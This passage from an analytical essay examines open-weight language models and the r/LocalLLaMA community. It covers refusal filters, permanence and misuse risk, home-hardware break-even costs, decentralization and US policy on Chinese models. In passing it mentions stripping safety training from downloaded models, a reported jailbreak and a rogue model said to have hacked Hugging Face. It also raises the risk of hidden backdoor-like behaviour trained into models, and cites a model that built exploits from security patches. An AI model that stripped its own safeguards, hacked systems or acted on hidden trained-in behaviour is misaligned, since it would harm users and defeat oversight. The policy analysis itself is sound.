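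The companies and the members therefore agree that filters block legitimate work, but disagree about whether preventing misuse justifies this. A program's owner and an attacker may use identical words to ask for its flaws, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will receive both requests. Members resent that filters meant to stop the attacker also block the owner. Their case is strongest for fiction and role-play, where the person who requests the text is usually its only reader. It is weaker for requests whose results someone can use against other people.

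Open weights let users decide what a model will refuse. They can remove the safety training, and the download does not include the company's classifiers, which run on its own servers. In practice, most people who want an uncensored model download one that someone else has altered. They then accept that person's standards, but they can choose among many such models or make their own.

### What the owner of the file has

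Anyone who downloads a model has the same weights for as long as they keep an intact copy. No company can retire that copy, redirect its name to another model or add a filter to it. Downloading therefore almost completely resolves the complaints about silent changes and withdrawal.

A saved model can still become outdated or stop running, though. It contains no information about events after its training, so a programmer who keeps one for five years will get advice about five-year-old software libraries unless they supply newer documents. It also needs a program that can read it, and updates to llama.cpp have stopped it from reading members' older model files. Anyone who wants a model to last should therefore store a working copy of the program with the weights, and may eventually need an old operating system too.

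The owner also cannot make the model again. Voss, in *The Model You Cannot Fork*, compares open weights to a finished loaf without the recipe. The owner can run the model and make limited changes by fine-tuning, but usually lacks the training data, the training code and the record of where the model failed in tests. Someone who had all of these would still need the money to train it. Voss cites an estimate of about $192 million for the final training run of Google's Gemini Ultra, and says the cost of such runs has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. These gaps matter more to someone who hopes to keep up with the companies than to someone who only wants the current model to keep working, because keeping up depends on other developers publishing new models.

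Members do not seem to keep a model for long. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research finding that users of open models switch to each new one as it overtakes the last. Most members will probably never need a model to last ten years. But people who switch by choice can keep the old model until they are satisfied with how the new one handles their own work, an option that users who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 did not have.

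### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection is that a scammer's copy is permanent too. A developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o from every user in about a day, and Anthropic answered a reported jailbreak with a new classifier. Neither would have been possible with published weights. The developer can release a better version, but people who prefer the dangerous one can keep it.

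Some members of r/LocalLLaMA welcome the fact that no one can withdraw released weights. They argue that companies which release weights make it harder to legislate against AI, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once the models are out. They respond to worries about misuse by saying that bad actors will exist anyway. One asked whether lacking a language model stops people from scamming others.

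They do not all agree. Lee and colleagues list 14 remarks that see the risk as high and 14 that see it as low. They give the total for the theme as 20, so some remarks may be counted twice or one of the figures may be wrong. Their printed example of high perceived risk is about companies that sell artificial companions, not published weights. The count shows that the community is divided, but it is little evidence of how opinion divides on this question.

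The reply about bad actors is true but incomplete, because scammers did not need language models but might cheat more people with them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with hosted models, web search and other existing tools. Suppose that scammers would steal $100 million in a year with the tools they have, and $103 million if a certain model were also available. The marginal risk is the extra $3 million, which the members' reply leaves out. Better defences, such as banks that delay suspicious payments, would reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse had not made this comparison, so in 2024 there was little basis for calling the added risk large or negligible.

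OpenAI made such a comparison in 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what a determined attacker might do. This version was weaker than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI already sold, and at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. Soon after the release, the security firm ESET reported ransomware that used a gpt-oss model to write its attack scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The prototype shows that this kind of misuse is feasible, but it is no evidence that criminals were doing it.

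Anthropic describes a newer comparison in its account of the June dispute. It gave the tasks from the jailbreak report to other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Kimi found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Like every other model Anthropic tested, it also produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, and the tasks were easy. One more open model would add little risk for work at that level.

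For harder tasks the answer could be different. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a developer published weights with that ability before others had it, attackers would gain something they could not get elsewhere, no classifier would block them, and the developer could not recall the weights. The bad actors who already exist would then make the release more dangerous, because they would use it. People also judge each open release against the tools that already exist, including earlier open releases, so a series of models could each pass the test while the total risk grew a great deal.

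A developer can reduce the danger by hosting a model first and releasing its weights later, after seeing how people misuse it and giving defenders time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit. The delay would matter little to members who want permanence more than novelty, and the hosted model's retirement would be a natural time to release the weights. GPT-4o is a harder case because OpenAI worried about users who became delusional or dependent, and those users might be among the people most eager to download it.

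## Cost and decentralization: who can afford to run models and who supplies them

Members of r/LocalLLaMA disagree about whether running a model at home saves money, partly because they count different costs. The total cost includes the machine, but once somebody owns a suitable one, each additional token costs only electricity. That low cost matters most to people who like to experiment, since a failed idea adds almost nothing to their bills. Lee and colleagues quote a member who found it "cheaper to play/research with smaller models" than to rent computing power.

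### When a home machine pays for itself

Another member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. That saves $47.50 per billion tokens, so a $2,000 machine would pay for itself after about 42 billion tokens. Processing that many would take about 27 years of nonstop use at 50 tokens a second, which is fast enough for chat, or 16 months at 1,000 tokens a second.

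Both results assume that electricity costs $2.50 per billion tokens. This makes the slow machine look cheaper than it is, because it has to stay on 20 times as long to do the same work. The last two columns below instead assume that every machine draws 300 watts and that electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Tokens a second | Break-even at $2.50 of electricity per billion tokens | Electricity per billion tokens at 300 watts | Break-even at that cost |
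|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 years | $250 | Never |
| 1,000 | 16 months | $12.50 | 20 months |
| 5,000 | 3 months | $2.50 | 3 months |

At 50 tokens a second, the owner spends $250 on electricity for what the API sells for $50. Even a machine drawing 60 watts would use $50 of electricity at that speed. On these assumptions, the member's figure fits a speed of about 5,000 tokens a second, which a good graphics card can reach with a small model if it processes many documents at once. The saving was therefore probably real, but it came from bulk processing. Someone who chats with a model for an hour each evening would probably find the API cheaper.

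Another member's estimate that an Apple M4 computer would take six years to break even includes the price of the machine, which the $20 calculation leaves out. Leaving it out is right only for people who already own a gaming computer.

Shared servers are cheaper mainly because they stay busy. A provider serves many customers at once and has customers at all hours, while a home machine used for one hour a day is idle 96% of the time. *The case against local LLMs*, an essay by a programmer who runs local models himself, cites a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory for $8,549, or $712 a month over a year. Spreading the price over only one year is unfavorable to local hardware, but even over four years it comes to $178 a month, which would buy a great many tokens from a provider.

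The essay also argues that local systems take labour to maintain. Somebody has to configure them, update them and patch their security holes, and most people would prefer to pay a company for that. Factories similarly generated their own electricity before they switched to the grid. The comparison explains why local models may remain a minority choice, but it leaves out privacy, since a power company doesn't need to see its customers' private letters to supply them with electricity.

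### Cheaper tokens, dearer memory

Hosted models keep getting cheaper for the same quality of work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold each year. The research group Epoch AI put the decline at about 13-fold a year in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026).

The owner of a home machine benefits from only part of this price decline. *The Price of Progress* attributes roughly a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, which an owner can get by downloading a more efficient model. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers, which don't make an existing machine cheaper to run. Suppose, in the example above, the API price falls tenfold to $5 per billion tokens, and a better model cuts the electricity cost to a third, or 83 cents. The saving shrinks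 to $4.17 per billion tokens, and the $2,000 machine now needs about 480 billion tokens to pay for itself.

Buying a machine has become harder because home users compete with data centres for memory chips. Supply agreements and AI orders take about half of the world's memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects PC shipments to fall about 14% in 2026.

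Developers can offset some of this by making models smaller. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, would normally need about 55 gigabytes, but 4-bit quantization and other methods bring it under 20. The model also uses speculative decoding, in which a small "drafter" model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. Checking several tokens takes little longer than producing one, because the computer reads the main model's weights from memory only once.

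### How far home models lag behind the best

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on one top gaming card, then priced under $2,500, matched the best scores any model had achieved 6 to 12 months earlier. Its latest figure, from May 2026, is an average lag of four months, but that covers open-weight models of any size, including many too large for any gaming card.

An estimate on r/LocalLLaMA in July 2026 put the lag at about 25 months. Estimates can differ this much because they depend on the machine and the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI cautions that small open models are especially likely to have been tuned this way, so the lag in real work may be longer than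 Epoch's figure.

A separate forecast gives a figure close to the subreddit's. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single 32-gigabyte card would match GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, in about 18 months. The best open models trail closed ones by four months, so a model on that card would trail closed models by about 22 months. But Osman called his forecast conservative, and some small models have caught up faster. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step towards a less dystopian future*, the AI researcher Colin Raffel points to a Qwen model with 35 billion weights that runs on a laptop. It scores about the same on one index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model from roughly half a year earlier.

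The shorter figures are probably reasonable for brief questions with checkable answers, but probably overstate how well small models do on long, unfamiliar tasks, such as the cryptographic problem that Buterin had to give to Claude.

Spending more on hardware can shorten the lag. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each. The model uses only 42 billion weights for each token, so at 8 bits per weight the computers must read about 42 gigabytes per token. Meta gives the memory speed as 1.2 terabytes a second. If each machine holds half the layers, the two take turns, and the ceiling is about 29 tokens a second. That is comfortable for one person, but it is the slow case in the table above, and the hardware costs far more than $2,000, so few people will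 buy it to save money.

### What open weights decentralize

Open weights spread the use of AI because anyone with the hardware can run a published model, and everyone else can choose between hosts. Meta listed seven API platforms for Muse Spark Open on the day of release. A choice of hosts gives customers much of the bargaining power that r/LocalLLaMA members want, even if almost none of those customers run the model at home.

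One member told the subreddit that training a good model was no longer possible "in a garage or a small university lab". Lee and colleagues cite Widder and colleagues, who argued that even the most open releases leave research and development concentrated, because building on them still takes data-centre-scale computing power. Volunteers also lack data on how people use models. A member pointed out that ChatGPT gives OpenAI a record of users' preferences that no builder of open models can match.

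Seger and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that open releases seldom spread governance or profits. The developer still chooses what to train, what to publish and on what terms. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called control by a single entity AI's biggest risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026). His remedy included letting Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. That may restrain Meta's managers, but it doesn't give a vote to the people who download its models.

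Raffel, who favours local models, doubts that they would spread the profits either. A company that can cheaply hand a job to an AI system has little reason to keep a worker just because they have a local model. He suggests fitting models so closely to one person that employers could get the model only by hiring that person. This would also require a way to prevent the models from being stolen. The members' claim that local AI prevents a few companies from controlling access is therefore strongest for models that already exist.

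### Meta's change of course and the Chinese suppliers

Meta's releases show how much the supply of new models depends on one company's plans. Meta changed its policy twice in about 16 months, and r/LocalLLaMA had no say in either decision. It released its last Llama models in April 2025, then introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 only on its own servers. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it, but Meta released no newer model for them to download until Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October under a licence with limited commercial terms, and Meta says many developers can use it for free.

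Members still got new models in the meantime because Chinese companies kept publishing them. In Epoch AI's May 2026 index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, compared with 141 for OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Buterin's isolated assistant also runs on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen.

Having several suppliers in two countries is better than depending on Meta alone, but Chinese companies could also stop releasing models. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China note that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

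Some open models also depend on closed ones through distillation, or training on another model's output. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data from its own Muse Spark. The House committees say Chinese developers took such data from American companies through fraudulent accounts. If they are right, better defences at those companies would slow the development of open models that rely on this data.

### Why companies publish weights

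Members explain a company's decision to give away an expensive model as "commoditizing the complement." Complements are products that people use together, such as printers and ink, and a cheaper printer lets the manufacturer sell more ink. Similarly, a company that earns money from advertising, cloud computing or chips can gain when models are free, while rivals that sell access to models lose. Members also noted that Meta's early release led many other people to base their projects on its designs, and some of those projects became industry standards.

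Few of the members in Lee and colleagues' study minded that companies publish weights out of self-interest. They cared more about whether both sides kept benefiting, and many of them earned money by fine-tuning models or installing them for businesses. This is sensible, but these companies will stop publishing weights when their interests change. Raffel worries that rising costs will make them stop, and wants public money to pay for open models. Those models would depend on governments instead, which many members trust no more than companies.

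### Regulation

Members argue that safety rules favor large companies because they can afford the fixed cost of compliance and volunteer projects cannot. Their example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to be able to shut them down, which is impossible for copies that other people have downloaded. However, the final text limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled, and the governor vetoed the bill.

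The US government has since been gentler with open models than members feared. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Not all large companies want more rules. Zuckerberg complained at the launch that restrictions on training data put American developers behind foreign ones. A rule that favours large companies can still prevent harm, so suspicion about who benefits does not settle whether to have it.

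Members also predict that a ban would create a black market. If trusted sites could not carry a model, people would get it through less secure channels and be more likely to download something malicious. The leak of the first LLaMA weights makes this believable. But a ban would still deter many casual users, and a black market can only circulate models that somebody has paid to train.

The House committees' main worry is dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that Chinese developers run at heavy losses, with state support, to win customers who will find it hard to leave. A model can be harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.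 The committees also say that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker for a downloaded model, since China cannot switch off a copy or refuse to service it. Hidden behaviour is a better reason for concern. Running the model at home does not remove it, and the owner has no practical way to find it by inspecting the weights. A Qwen model on a disconnected laptop cannot send anything to China, but an agent with access to files and the internet could carry out hidden behaviour that its developer trained into it.

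The committees' remaining argument is that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a slightly longer lag of six to seven months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and also describes a test in which that model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The difference of a month or two hardly affects the committees' argument. Open models can also be used for defense. Geo News reports that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed ones restrict security work.

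The White House is considering a mild response, which Reuters described in November 2026. American companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials hope to discourage the practice without restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, which the plan would affect, replied that it uses few Chinese models and runs them only through American providers. The Chinese embassy objected to politicizing trade and technology.

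With disclosure, people at home could still download whatever models they like. The committees' first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", could affect them more because it might give them more models to choose from.
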